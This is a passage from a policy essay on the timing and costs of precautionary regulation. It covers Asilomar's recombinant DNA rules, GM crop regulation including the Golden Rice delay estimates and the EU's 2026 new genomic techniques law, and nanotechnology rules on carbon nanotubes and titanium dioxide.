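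The actions met their immediate aims. Scientists observed the moratorium, agreed on rules and followed them, and private companies complied even though the guidelines did not bind them. Grace cautions that selection partly explains this success, since people remember the actions that turned out to matter.

Grace is least confident that the precautions would have worked against a real danger. Suppose an organism would escape and cause an outbreak about once a month, and the rules halve that chance. If it causes a brief stomach ache, the rules prevent half the harm, but if it would destroy civilisation, they delay the disaster by only about a month. The weakened bacteria would also have protected people less than their makers believed.

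It is also unclear whether the scientists would have kept the moratorium going if the danger had looked worse. They wanted to continue their research and feared outside regulation. Berg and Watson both noticed that researchers tended to think their own experiments were safe and other people's were risky. Pollack admitted that he would probably have explained away his own warning if it had threatened his work.

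### What the delay cost

Nobody seems to have measured the full effect of the delay, but the dates give rough limits on the research time lost. The moratorium stopped the listed experiments for seven months, and the strict rules then lasted 46 months, until January 1979. If those rules slowed the affected research by only a tenth, the total loss was about 12 months. But Peterson reports that the experiments resumed only after the guidelines came out in mid-1976. If so, the halt lasted 23 months, and if the rules then halved the pace of research for another 30, the loss was about 38 months. Both slowdown rates are guesses, and the estimated loss of one to three years applies only to the restricted experiments.

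Part of the delay came after the main doubts had been settled. The looser rules took effect a year and a half after the Falmouth meeting of mid-1977. In the meantime, the NIH consulted the public, completed an environmental review and tried to head off a federal law. The guidelines closely resembled the repealable rule in the earlier 20-year example, except that repeal was slow.

Other burdens were direct. Adapting Berg's laboratory cost tens of thousands of dollars, and Fredrickson spent between a third and half of his working hours on the controversy from 1976 to 1978. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* (Cassata and de Chadarevian, 2025) describes a high-containment laboratory that European scientists built in Heidelberg. It soon became obsolete when governments relaxed the rules.

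The effect on medicine is harder to trace. In 1978 a Harvard team that wanted to copy the human insulin gene had to travel to a military laboratory at Porton Down in England for adequate containment, and its experiment failed. Genentech avoided the strictest rules by building the gene from chemicals, and human insulin reached patients in 1982. Diabetics already had insulin from pigs and cattle, so a delay of a year or two probably did them limited harm.

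Delay might have done more harm in the case of growth hormone. Doctors used hormone taken from the glands of dead people until 1985, when they learned it could transmit Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain disorder. More than a hundred people in France died after treatment, mostly from batches used between 1983 and 1985. An earlier recombinant hormone might have saved some of them. But Genentech had made the hormone by 1979, and testing and approval took another six years, so the 1976 rules may have had little to do with the delay.

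The rules also had benefits that did not depend on the danger being real. Berg and Church both named better laboratory safety as one of Asilomar's most important results. Scheffler (2025), in *Asilomar Goes Underground*, argues that local rules around Boston, which went beyond the NIH's, helped the biotechnology industry by giving companies and investors a predictable place to build. The area now has the world's densest cluster of biotechnology firms. It also has Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, so the rules may be only part of the reason, but they clearly did not drive the industry away.

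### Three memories of Asilomar

In February 2025, a meeting at Asilomar marked the fiftieth anniversary of the original conference. Clark (2025), in *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*, reports that one of the meeting's organisers, the historian Luis Campos, described three competing memories of that conference. Some people remember it as a model of scientists governing themselves responsibly, some as a needless disruption that harmed science, and some as an exclusive exercise by an elite that wanted to avoid outside control.

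People who remember the conference differently compare it with different alternatives. Those who admire its self-government usually compare it with a rigid federal law, and the quick revision of 1979 supports them. Berg also believed that scientists earned the public's trust by raising the alarm about their own work. Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, replies that self-regulation may win public acceptance for a while but has ultimately produced "reactive distrust". Baskin, Gatter and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Regulation of Science*, had already used the history of the first NIH guidelines to argue that self-regulation is feasible. Answering Hurlbut's point about trust would require evidence of how public opinion changed, not just evidence that self-regulation is feasible.

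People who remember the rules as needless disruption are comparing them with no rules, and theirs is the only one of the three views that implies the rules came too early. Their view is strong in hindsight, because the danger proved tiny. It is much weaker given what people knew when the rules were made, since the main experiments that showed this came after 1975.

Some people remember the Asilomar meeting as exclusive and would have preferred a broader one. The organisers left ethics and biological weapons off the agenda. Science for the People, a group of left-wing scientists, sent an open letter demanding public participation, but the meeting never formally discussed it. Cobb (2025), in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*, notes the absence of Matthew Meselson, a biologist who campaigned against biological weapons. Leaving these weapons off the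 agenda mattered because the Soviet Union later used genetic engineering to develop them.

Shobita Parthasarathy, a professor of public policy at the University of Michigan, makes a wider criticism, summarised in the Ford School of Public Policy's *Viewing Asilomar from the Global South* (2025). Parthasarathy argues that Asilomar reinforced the idea that only scientific experts should guide such rules and that physical risks matter most. As a result, Western scientists dismissed poorer countries' later economic and political objections, including objections to patents on genetically modified crops.

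Berg and David Baltimore, another organiser, had defended the narrow agenda by arguing that the meeting succeeded because it kept to scientific questions. That may be true of an agreement reached in four days, but it does not rule out wider participation later. The NIH added non-scientists to its advisory committee in 1978. Fredrickson at first feared they would not understand the science, but later supported the change.

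Cambridge, Massachusetts, had gone further in 1976, when the city council imposed a three-month moratorium on recombinant DNA research and appointed a citizens' review board. Its members included clerical workers, physicians and a former mayor. In January 1977 the board recommended that the research go ahead with somewhat stricter safeguards than the NIH required.

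## Counting the cost of caution: genetically modified crops

The NIH rules may have delayed some laboratory research by one to three years. When developers took gene splicing to the farm, the delays grew longer and affected products that people might otherwise have been eating already.

The opportunity cost of a rule is the value of the benefits people would have had, or had sooner, without it. These losses are easy to overlook because nobody can identify the victims. If a new food poisons ten people, doctors can name them and they can sue. But if a delay in approving a more nutritious crop leaves ten children blind, their parents will blame a poor diet, and nobody can tell which blind children the crop would have helped. Officials therefore face angrier critics when they approve a product too soon than when they approve it too late.

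Leaving these losses out can change the verdict. In the earlier 20-year example, the rule cost 1 a year. Suppose it also blocks benefits worth 4 a year, for a total cost of 5. If the danger is real, acting early costs 100 and waiting costs 150. If it is not, acting early and later repealing the rule costs 25, while waiting costs nothing. Acting early is then the better choice only if the chance of danger is above 33%, compared with 6% when the blocked benefits were left out.

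### Two regimes for the same crops

The United States and the European Union both wrote rules for GM organisms before any farmer grew a GM crop commercially.

| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Main rules | Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology, 1986 | Directive 90/220 of 1990, replaced by Directive 2001/18 in 2001 |
| Legal basis | Existing laws on food, pesticides and plant pests | New laws specific to GM organisms |
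| What triggers review | Mainly the product's features and intended use | The use of genetic modification to make it |
| Food safety checks | Voluntary consultation with the Food and Drug Administration | Compulsory assessment and approval before sale |
| Result | More than 90% of maize, soya and cotton is GM | Farmers grow one insect-resistant maize, mostly in Spain |

The American framework regulated GM crops partly by how they were made, since the Department of Agriculture mostly reviewed plants whose developers had used DNA from a plant pest. But it was far lighter than Europe's and came four years earlier, so people who say that Europe regulated GM crops too early are probably objecting to what the European rules required rather than to their date.

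Europe's rules on GM crops tightened over time. After October 1998 the EU approved no new GM crops, and in June 1999 several member states said they would block approvals until stricter rules on labelling and tracing were in place. The halt ended in May 2004, when the European Commission approved imports of a GM sweetcorn.

The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization in 2003 about the EU's halt on approvals of GM crops. In 2006 a WTO panel ruled that the halt had caused "undue delay" in the EU's own approval procedures, including in 24 of the 27 individual applications the panel examined. It also ruled against bans in six member states. It did not decide whether GM crops were safe or whether the EU could require approval before sale. The EU lost because it had failed to apply its rules in time, so the ruling does not show that the rules themselves were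 premature.

Britain used the halt to gather evidence. Researchers split about 200 fields, planting half of each with a herbicide-tolerant GM crop and half with an ordinary variety, and in 2003 reported how many weeds and insects lived in each half. GM beet and oilseed rape supported less wildlife than the ordinary crops, because the herbicide farmers could spray on them killed more weeds. GM maize supported more, partly because farmers were treating ordinary maize with an even harsher herbicide.

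Caution about GM crops cost European farmers money. Julian Park and colleagues at the University of Reading estimated in 2011 that growing GM crops wherever they offered an advantage would raise EU farmers' margins by €443 million to €929 million a year. The estimate assumes that farmers could have sold the harvest, which is doubtful because large European supermarkets began removing GM ingredients from their own brands around 1999.

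### Which harm to count

The most thorough review of GM food safety is the US National Academies' report of 2016. Its committee examined about 900 studies and found no substantiated evidence that the GM foods on sale were riskier to eat than conventional ones. It also compared disease trends in the United States and Canada, where people had eaten GM food since the 1990s, with those in Britain and western Europe, where few had. It found no pattern in cancer or other illnesses that suggested GM food was a cause. A comparison this broad could miss a small effect but would probably have revealed a large one.

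Newer evidence supports the same conclusion. In 2019, an EU-funded project reported no adverse effects in rats fed a herbicide-tolerant GM maize for two years. The health researcher Nina Gloriani goes further in ISAAA's *The Future of Food and Law II* (2026), a pro-biotechnology organisation's account of a workshop for Philippine judges. She says that data from 2016 to 2025 confirm the absence of harm to health. An industry group co-organised the workshop, so her summary deserves less weight than the Academies' review.

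If illness from eating GM food is the only harm that counts, Europe's rules look much too strict in hindsight, though they looked more reasonable at the time. In the 1990s an American seed company put a Brazil nut gene into soya to improve it as animal feed. Tests showed that the new protein could trigger nut allergies, and the company abandoned the project before selling any of the soya. The GM foods on sale are safe partly because developers tested them, although the American system, which relied on voluntary consultation, also kept this soya off the market.

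The verdict changes if the assessment also includes herbicide-resistant weeds. In 1996 American farmers began planting soya that tolerated the weedkiller glyphosate, and many came to rely on that one chemical. By 2000 a glyphosate-resistant weed had appeared in Delaware, and more than a dozen resistant species have since appeared in the United States. The National Academies called resistant weeds a major agricultural problem.

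American regulators had done more to delay resistance in insects than in weeds. Many GM crops carry a gene from the bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis* (Bt) that makes them poisonous to certain insects. The Environmental Protection Agency required farmers who grew Bt crops to plant some non-Bt crops nearby, so that insects without resistance would survive and breed with resistant ones. The National Academies concluded that this had helped to delay resistance. Growers of glyphosate-tolerant crops had no comparable duty. Weeds and insects spread resistance in different ways, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that the United States lacked a particular rule, rather than simply regulating too little or too late.

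Europe's strict GM rules were poorly aimed at this harm too. Farmers can create resistant weeds by overusing a herbicide on any crop that tolerates it, including varieties bred without genetic modification, which the rules did not cover.

Control of the seed market is a third kind of harm that opponents of GM crops often raise, and strict rules may have made it worse. Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti (2026) point out in *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* that the studies the EU requires often bring development costs to several tens of millions of euros, which in effect limits the market to large multinational companies.

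### Golden Rice and the lives lost to delay

Golden Rice is the most cited example of the harm caused by caution about GM crops. Researchers added two genes that make the grain produce beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Vitamin A deficiency blinds 250,000 to 500,000 children a year, and more than half of them die within a year of losing their sight.

Wesseler and Zilberman (2014), in *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition*, estimated what India had lost by going ten years without Golden Rice, which they assumed could have been on sale in 2002. They used the pessimistic scenario from an earlier study of its likely effect, in which the rice would save about 204,000 healthy life-years annually. Healthy life-years are lost to early death and to illness, with years of illness weighted by severity.

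They then compared a programme starting in 2002 with the same programme starting in 2012, discounting future years at 3% so that a life-year saved later counted for less than one saved sooner. The programme was worth 5.567 million life-years if it started in 2002 and 4.142 million if it started in 2012. They estimate the loss from the delay as the difference, about 1.425 million life-years, or 2.041 million without discounting.

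They also asked why a government would accept such a loss. With each life-year valued at $500, the rice had a net value to India of $2.76 billion. In their model, the government suspects that the rice also has a hidden, irreversible cost, sees a 50% chance that the suspicion is groundless, and expects to find out in about ten years. Under these assumptions, it delays only if the suspected cost exceeds 61% of the rice's net value, which is about $1.7 billion, or $199 million a year over a decade.

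Wesseler and Zilberman treat this figure as a measure of the opposition's power, but they inferred it from the delay itself rather than from direct observation. That inference is valid only if the government had a finished crop to approve. If breeders had nothing ready, the lack of approval is not evidence of what officials feared.

### How much of the delay came from rules

Glenn Davis Stone, an anthropologist then at Washington University in St. Louis, and Dominic Glover of the University of Sussex argue that Golden Rice was not ready. Their *Disembedding grain* (2016) examines the rice in the Philippines, the only country where its release was then near. They reported that researchers were still struggling to breed lines that yielded as well as ordinary rice, according to WashU's *Genetically modified Golden Rice falls short on lifesaving promises*. The International Rice Research Institute,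 which led the breeding, had acknowledged that yields were "not consistent across locations and seasons", in a statement quoted by GMWatch, a group that campaigns against GM crops.

Activists destroyed a Golden Rice test plot in 2013, but Stone and Glover wrote in The Conversation's *The Philippines has rated Golden Rice safe* that the rice's problems "have little to do with activists". The Genetic Literacy Project, which supports biotechnology, objects that campaigners have overstated the 2016 article's conclusions about activists.

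The rice that existed in 2002 contained about 1.6 micrograms of beta-carotene per gram, while lines developed by 2005 contained up to about 35. A variety launched in 2002 could therefore hardly have delivered the benefits in the estimate.

Wesseler and Zilberman (2016), in *Golden Rice*, replied that the 2002 date came from experienced breeders and that regulation had slowed the breeding. Each time researchers insert genes into a plant, the genes land in a different place in its DNA. Regulators call each successful insertion an event and require a separate approval for it. Because each approval is expensive, developers tend to pick one event and cross it into local varieties over many generations. Testing several events in parallel would have raised the chance of success.

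Later research partly supports this reply. In 2017 Indian scientists reported that plants carrying one of the main Golden Rice events were stunted and yielded poorly because the inserted DNA had disrupted one of the rice's genes. The breeders then had to rely on another event. The bad insertion was a technical failure, but rules that discouraged parallel work probably lengthened the delay it caused. The Filipino plant breeder Emil Javier, quoted in *Golden Rice's unfulfilled promise*, likewise blames both the time needed to perfect the technology and the lengthy regulatory steps.

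Both sides could therefore be partly right, and the size of the loss depends on when the rice would have been ready under lighter rules. The table applies Wesseler and Zilberman's figures to other dates, counting only the delay from each date to 2012, where their estimate stops.

| When a useful rice would have been ready without the extra rules | Years of delay due to rules | Life-years lost, undiscounted | Life-years lost, discounted |
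|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 (their assumption) | 10 | 2.04 million | 1.42 million |
| 2007 | 5 | 1.02 million | 0.66 million |
| 2010 | 2 | 0.41 million | 0.25 million |
| 2012 or later | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The 2002 row is very hard to defend because the early rice contained so little beta-carotene. A date of 2007 is also optimistic, since it would have left breeders only two years to cross the improved lines into Indian varieties and test them. If the rice would have been ready in 2010, India still lost about 250,000 healthy life-years because of the rules, a very large loss for protection against a danger that nobody has found. If the rice would not have been ready until after 2012, the rules caused no loss in that decade, though they may have caused deaths later.

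These numbers also depend on who would have eaten the rice. WashU's *No clear path for Golden Rice to reach consumers* (2020) reports Stone's finding that most Filipino families at risk of vitamin A deficiency could not grow the rice themselves. If half as many Indian families had eaten it as the estimate assumes, every figure in the table would fall by about half. Other remedies could also have reduced the benefit. Wesseler and Zilberman accept that the Philippines cut vitamin A deficiency without Golden Rice, which is one reason they chose India.

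### The court ban in the Philippines

The Philippines approved Golden Rice for commercial growing in July 2021 and registered a variety in 2022. On 17 April 2024 the Court of Appeals revoked the permits for Golden Rice and a Bt eggplant in a case brought by Greenpeace and MASIPAG, a network of farmers and scientists. The reporter Bautista writes that the court cited a lack of "full scientific certainty" about the crops' effects. The court modified its ruling in August 2024 but kept the order against both crops, and PhilRice, the government institute that developed the rice, asked the Supreme Court to overturn it.

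The ban remained in force in December 2025, when Manila Bulletin's *Philippines' genetically engineered crops development in limbo* (2025) reported that the Supreme Court was still reviewing the case. No later decision appears to have changed this.

Unlike the delay in India, this one clearly has a legal cause, because the Philippines already had an approved and registered variety. A 2004 study estimated the rice's net benefit to the country at $16 million to $88 million a year. At that rate, the ban had cost roughly $40 million to $230 million by December 2026. Even the lower figure may be too high, because the deficiency has become less common since 2004 and farmers would have adopted the rice gradually.

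The court's reasoning is close to the strong form of the precautionary principle, but the Philippines does not apply that standard to every GM crop. Farmers there grow GM maize on about 741,000 hectares, and in April 2026 regulators approved a different GM rice, with extra iron and zinc. Davao Today's *MASIPAG flags biosafety concerns over approval of iron-zinc enriched rice* (2026) reports that MASIPAG opposes this rice too.

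### Whether strict rules bought trust

Europe's experience gives little support to the argument that strict rules are worth the lost benefits because they build the public trust without which nobody would buy the crops. The 1990 directive was already in force when the first large shipments of GM soya arrived in 1996, yet public opinion turned sharply against GM food over the next few years. In surveys for the European Commission, optimism about biotechnology fell through the 1990s.

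The rules may not have caused the fall. In March 1996, after years of reassurance from ministers, the British government admitted that "mad cow disease" had probably spread to people through beef. Europeans had good reason to distrust officials who called a food safe, whatever the rules on GM crops required.

Light rules did not guarantee trust either. In a Pew Research Center survey in 2019 and 2020, 38% of Americans said GM foods were unsafe to eat and 27% said they were safe.

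In experiments reported in 2005, Peter Wiedemann and Holger Schütz found that telling people about precautionary measures against radiation from mobile phone networks made them more worried. People may reasonably infer that a government would not guard against something harmless. European shoppers who learned that GM crops needed their own laws, laboratories and labels could have drawn the same conclusion.

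The best evidence that a rule can build trust comes from Vermont, which required labels on GM food in July 2016. Jane Kolodinsky and Jayson Lusk compared attitudes in Vermont and the rest of the United States before and after the labels appeared. Opposition to GM food fell by 19% in Vermont relative to the other states. Labels let shoppers decide for themselves, so they may build trust without the delays of a slow approval process. But Vermont is one small state, and federal law overrode its rule within weeks. In Europe, where labels have been compulsory since the late 1990s, shops responded by avoiding products that would need them.

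### The EU law on new genomic techniques

Since 2012 researchers have been able to use the gene-editing tool CRISPR to change a plant's DNA at a chosen point, often without adding genes from another species. Breeders could produce many of the same changes by older methods. In July 2018 the EU's Court of Justice nevertheless ruled that plants made with such techniques fell under the 2001 directive on genetically modified organisms.

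On 17 June 2026 the EU adopted a separate law for plants whose developers changed the DNA at targeted points or inserted genes only from plants that breeders could already cross with the crop. Mazzantini (2026) describes the law's two categories in *EU Parliament gives the green light to new genomic techniques*. Category 1 plants have limited changes, similar to those of conventional breeding, and the law treats them much like ordinary varieties, though seed packets must still carry a label and a public database will list the plants. Category 2 plants have more complex changes and still need a risk assessment and authorisation.

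The new law keeps herbicide-tolerant plants out of category 1, and its preamble gives resistant weeds as a reason, a lesson lawmakers took from the American experience. But the preamble also states that the weed problem can arise "regardless of the breeding technique", and the law does nothing about tolerant crops from conventional breeding.

Lawmakers officially presented the reform as an update to old rules, not as the correction of an early mistake. The European Commission says scientific advances "outpaced" a framework adopted before the new techniques existed, which is the pacing problem described earlier. The preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026) cites a Commission study that found the old rules unfit for certain new techniques and sometimes "disproportionate". But it also finds no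 sign that the rules for older GM crops, which carry genes from unrelated species, need to change. On this account, the rules of 1990 and 2001 were right for the crops they were written for, and the EU was late only in updating them.

Some politicians were harsher. Jessica Polfjärd, who led the negotiations for the Parliament, told Bruins in *Europe Can't Afford to Fall Behind* that EU rules had been "stifling the use of new technology" for too long. Scholars who oppose strict rules also tend to fault the later rules. In their 2025 editorial *Innovation and biotechnology*, Smyth and Pavlovich consider regulation in the first 25 years after Asilomar mostly proportionate to the risks and say it went wrong around 2000. They link the later barriers to continued food insecurity for hundreds of millions of people. That claim goes well beyond the evidence, since war and poverty cause much of the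 world's hunger and even Golden Rice had serious breeding problems.

Opponents of the reform think the EU is making its mistake now. Greens/EFA, the Green group in the Parliament, argues in *From lab to fork without anyone’s knowledge* that the law violates the precautionary principle and will give more power to the few companies that hold the patents. The campaign group Save Our Seeds warns, in a statement reproduced in GMWatch's *More reactions to EU deregulation of new GMOs*, that ignoring public concern could "once again" prove a decisive mistake. Unlike Polfjärd, it takes the 1990s as a warning against moving too fast.

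The new law came into force on 16 July 2026 but will not apply until 17 July 2028, almost ten years after the court's ruling. Until then, gene-edited plants remain under the old rules. The NIH loosened its guidelines on recombinant DNA within three years of issuing them. A European rule of this kind has been far harder to undo, so by the reasoning in the earlier 20-year example, lawmakers needed stronger evidence of danger before adopting it.

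## When the regulated category breaks up: nanotechnology

The EU wrote its 2026 law on new genomic techniques partly because "genetically modified" had come to cover plants with very different risks. The word "nanotechnology" came to cover an even more varied group. In the early 2000s, governments and campaigners treated nanotechnology as one coming revolution. Twenty years later, the word covered computer chips, battery parts, sunscreens and many other products, most of which shared only the very small size of their parts.

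To judge a rule's timing, we compare its date with the date of a warning or a harm, so all the dates must concern the same thing. Suppose ten materials share one name. One will do harm worth 30 if nobody regulates it, and the other nine are safe. Regulating each material costs 5. Two critics who agree on these facts can still disagree about timing. One considers the whole category and concludes that any rule would be premature, because regulating all ten materials would cost 50 to prevent a loss of 30. The other considers only the dangerous material and concludes that the government was inexcusably late, because spending 5 would have prevented the loss.

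If officials can't tell which material is dangerous, waiting is better, costing 30 rather than 50. But if a test costing 10 would identify it, testing and then regulating only that material costs 15. So the date the category was regulated matters less than the date someone could have told its materials apart.

### One coming revolution

President Bill Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative in January 2000, and Congress gave it a permanent legal basis in December 2003. More than thirty American agencies took part and had spent about $40 billion on research by 2023.

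Nanotechnology raised sweeping fears as well as hopes. Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, warned in *Wired* magazine about "grey goo", an imagined disaster in which tiny machines copy themselves until they have consumed everything on Earth. The ETC Group, a campaign organisation that had fought GM crops, first called in 2002 for an immediate stop to commercial production of new nanomaterials, as quoted in Foresight Institute's *Call for moratorium on commercial nanomaterials*. In *Size Matters!* (2003), it added that there appeared to be no government rules in Europe or North America to keep workers or consumers safe. This was an exaggeration, since general workplace and product laws applied, but those laws seldom made a firm retest a familiar substance when it started making the particles smaller.

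People in nanotechnology worried about a repeat of the backlash against GM crops. In 2003 the chemist Vicki Colvin told a congressional panel that the industry could be "derailed" if scientists did not answer the safety questions early. According to Scientific American's *Nanotech*, Colvin wanted 3% to 5% of the research budget to go to studying environmental effects. The Environmental Protection Agency had set aside $4 million for such work that year.

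In June 2003 the British government asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering for an independent study of nanotechnology, which they published in July 2004 as *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies*. Their working group defined the nanoscale as running from 100 nanometres (nm), about an eight-hundredth of the width of a human hair, down to the size of an atom. Materials can behave differently at that scale, partly because small particles have more surface for their weight and so react more readily. The group found that the activities called "nanotechnology" shared only their tiny dimensions, so it used the plural, "nanotechnologies".

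The working group saw no evidence that anyone would build self-replicating machines in the foreseeable future, and concluded that many nanotechnologies posed no new health risk. It worried almost entirely about loose particles and tubes that people might breathe in or that might escape into soil and water. It recommended restricting workers' exposure to airborne carbon nanotubes, which might have asbestos-like effects, and prohibiting the use of loose nanoparticles to clean up groundwater. It also asked for a research centre on these hazards, funded at £5–6 million a year for ten years.

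### Rules by particle size

No government adopted the moratorium. The EU and France instead added requirements to existing law, or wrote narrow new ones, over about fifteen years.

| Rule | Date | What it covers | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU chemicals law (REACH) | 2007, with specific nano requirements from 2020 | Substances that a firm makes or imports at a tonne or more a year | Registration with safety data, and since 2020 separate information on nano-sized forms |
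| EU definition of a nanomaterial | 2011, revised 2022 | Materials in which at least half the particles, by number, measure 1–100 nm in some dimension | Nothing by itself, but other laws can adopt it |
| French register | 2013 | Nano-sized substances, from 100 grams a year | A yearly declaration of quantities and uses |
| EU cosmetics law | 2013 | Insoluble or long-lasting ingredients deliberately made at 1–100 nm | The word "nano" in brackets after the ingredient's name |

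A size limit gives officials something they can measure, as do the computing thresholds that some AI laws use to identify powerful models, but it is a poor guide to danger. A powder in which 60 of every 100 particles are 50 nm wide and the other 40 are 1,000 nm wide meets the EU definition of a nanomaterial, even though the large particles make up 99.98% of its weight. With 40 small particles and 60 large ones, the powder would fall outside the definition, although a person breathing it would still inhale many nanoparticles.

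### Long carbon nanotubes

A carbon nanotube is a rolled sheet of carbon atoms, usually a few nanometres across and sometimes thousands of times as long. It can have a single wall or many nested walls. Carbon nanotubes are very strong and conduct electricity well. Some manufacturers assumed that nanotubes were no more dangerous than graphite, which is also made of carbon.

The 2004 working group had only an analogy with asbestos to go on. Four years later, toxicologists at the University of Edinburgh tested that analogy. Yong (2008), in *Carbon nanotubes could behave like asbestos*, describes how Craig Poland and colleagues injected four samples of nanotubes, two long and two short, and long and short asbestos fibres into the abdominal cavities of mice. The lining of this cavity resembles the one around the lungs, where asbestos causes the cancer mesothelioma. The long fibres of both materials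 caused strong inflammation and scar-like clumps of immune cells, which form when white blood cells cannot digest a fibre because it is too long. Science News' *Asbestos-like nanotubes* reports that short asbestos fibres and short or tangled nanotubes did not have these effects.

Officials learned from the experiment which nanotubes to worry about, though it did not show that nanotubes cause cancer or that inhaled nanotubes travel from the lungs to that lining. Firms were already making thousands of tonnes of nanotubes a year, and Chemistry World's *Mouse study confirms long straight nanofibres could pose a health risk* reported that the workers who made and disposed of them were most likely to be at risk.

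In 2010 the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) proposed limiting workers' exposure to nanotubes to 7 micrograms per cubic metre of air, averaged over eight hours. Its *Current Intelligence Bulletin 65* (2013) lowered the limit to 1 microgram and recommended that employers monitor workers' health. NIOSH explained that it had known in 2010 that harm was possible below 1 microgram, but that laboratories could not then reliably measure less than 7. It therefore waited to recommend the lower limit until laboratories could measure it. The limit was only a recommendation, so employers did not have to follow it. They could have acted sooner without precise measurements, because enclosing the equipment and extracting the air appeared to work for nanotubes as they do for other dusts.

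The evidence on cancer came later. In 2014 IARC, the World Health Organization's cancer agency, judged one product, a stiff multi-walled nanotube called MWCNT-7, possibly carcinogenic to humans. IARC's *Some Nanomaterials and Some Fibres* (2017) lists every other nanotube as unclassifiable for lack of evidence. In 2016 Japanese researchers reported lung cancer in rats that had breathed MWCNT-7 for two years.

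The EU's scientific committee on chemical risks recommended a wider classification in March 2022. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/2564* (2024) adopted it over objections from industry, and it has applied since 1 May 2026. The classification treats multi-walled carbon tubes as presumed human carcinogens when inhaled if they are at least 5 micrometres long and from 30 nm to just under 3 micrometres wide. A tube near the upper limit is about thirty times too wide to count as a nanomaterial. These size limits closely follow the ones inspectors use to count airborne asbestos fibres, so the EU ended up regulating the tubes as a kind of fibre.

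This classification affects workers, because European employers must replace a presumed carcinogen if they can and otherwise keep exposure as low as is technically possible. CIRS's *EU Drafts Update to REACH Annex XVII to Further Regulate CMR Substances* reports that the European Commission published a draft in January 2026 that would also stop firms selling the tubes to consumers. The Commission sent the draft to the Council of member states in July, and it does not appear to have become law yet.

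How late regulation came depends on the regulatory measure. Precautions in factories were reasonable from 2004, because they were cheap and the analogy with asbestos was good. A formal cancer label was hard to justify before about 2014 to 2016, so the EU was at most about ten years late, including the four years between the committee's opinion and the label taking effect. Nobody can yet say how much harm the delay caused. IARC found too little evidence in humans to judge whether nanotubes cause cancer, and mesothelioma usually appears twenty to fifty years after exposure, so the health of nanotube workers so far is weak evidence of safety.

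Even "long carbon nanotubes" may be too broad a category. Osmond McLeod, in *Durability and inflammogenic impact of carbon nanotubes compared with asbestos fibres*, soaked nanotubes in a liquid that imitates lung fluid. After ten weeks, one long type had broken into shorter pieces and no longer inflamed mice. According to the National Law Review, a trade body for Japanese companies in Europe argued in 2022 that regulators should assess each type separately. Ahmed, Naiki-Ito and colleagues (2025), in *A Review of the Carcinogenic Potential of Thick Rigid and Thin Flexible*, still describe the cancer risk of multi-walled tubes as poorly defined.

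### Titanium dioxide

Titanium dioxide is a white pigment in paint, paper, toothpaste and, until recently, European sweets and chewing gum. Manufacturers had used it for decades before anyone spoke of nanotechnology. They aim for grains of 200 to 300 nm, which scatter light best, but a good share come out below 100 nm.

The 2004 working group discussed it mainly as an ingredient of sunscreen. The group found some evidence that the particles do not pass through healthy skin but was unsure about skin damaged by sunburn or eczema. The EU now permits the nano form in sunscreens but not in sprays that people could inhale.

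Swallowing titanium dioxide, which is used as a food colour, raised a different concern. The European Food Safety Authority reviewed it in 2016 and found no clear danger, but asked for more data. After writing new guidance on testing nanoparticles, the authority reviewed it again and concluded in May 2021 that it could no longer call the additive safe. It could not rule out that the particles damage DNA, so it could not set a safe daily amount. The EU banned titanium dioxide in food in January 2022, giving firms six months to adjust. Canadian and British officials reviewed the evidence and did not ban it. In 2023 the international expert committee that advises the World Health Organization on food additives reaffirmed that it saw no need for a limit.

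If the international committee is right, the ban was a false alarm, but it cost little because the additive only makes food whiter and manufacturers can use starch or chalk instead. In the earlier 20-year example, a rule that cost little was worth adopting even at a low probability of danger. That reasoning supports the European ban better than it supports Europe's delays over GM crops, which may have held up more useful products.

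The cancer label for the powder was less successful. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court of Justice upholds the annulment of the classification of titanium* (2025), a French agency proposed in 2016 to classify titanium dioxide as a carcinogen when inhaled. The EU's risk committee supported the weaker label of "suspected" carcinogen in 2017, and the Commission adopted it in 2019 for powders in which at least 1% of the material was particles of 10 micrometres or less. That cutoff is a hundred times the upper size limit for a nanoparticle. Manufacturers and users sued, and the EU's General Court annulled the label in November 2022.

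The dispute was over an experiment in which rats developed lung tumours after breathing titanium dioxide nanoparticles. Rats can get tumours from almost any dust if they breathe more than their lungs can clear, so the result meant little if the lungs had been overloaded. The committee used the density of single particles to calculate how full the lungs had been. But the particles form clumps with gaps inside, which take up more room for the same weight, so the lungs may have been fuller than the committee thought.

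France and the Commission appealed. In February 2025 the Advocate General, who advises the Court of Justice, recommended restoring the label, as Mondaq reports. On 1 August 2025 the Court upheld the annulment. It held that the lower court had overstepped by deciding for itself which density was appropriate, but had correctly found that the committee had not considered everything relevant to the study.

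The ruling shows that the Commission acted on a faulty assessment. That criticism is fair even without hindsight, because the clumping was known at the time. But the ruling does not show that the dust is harmless, so the label has not been proven a false alarm. The claim that titanium dioxide was regulated too early is therefore reasonable for the cancer label, doubtful for the food ban and wrong for sunscreen.

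### Competing accounts of what happened

Andrew Maynard and Sean Dudley of Arizona State University think early foresight worked for nanotechnology. In a 2023 article in The Conversation, based on their commentary in *Nature Nanotechnology*, they say American agencies involved activists, teachers and social scientists as well as engineers, which led to partnerships and technical standards that let the field thrive. They recommend the same approach for AI, where they think governments have listened mostly to company leaders and technical experts. They also warn that the chance to influence a new technology's direction ends early.

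Nobody seems to have published a direct reply, but Maynard's own earlier statements were less positive. "We still have a chance to get it right", he said in *Nanotechnology* (2008), a press release for a commentary he had written with Hansen and others, but he added that the field was "not there yet". A year later he wrote the foreword to Responsible Nano Forum's *A beacon or just a landmark?* (2009), a collection of comments on the 2004 report. He complained that research funders had disregarded the report's advice on carbon nanotubes, and that firms and agencies had released loose nanoparticles into soil or groundwater at 45 sites, a practice the academies had wanted prohibited. Maynard may have had reason to sound gloomy in 2009, when he was pressing for action, and cheerful in 2023, when he wanted AI developers to follow nanotechnology's example. Progress may also have come after 2009.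 But the earlier account is better evidence for the early years because he wrote it at the time.

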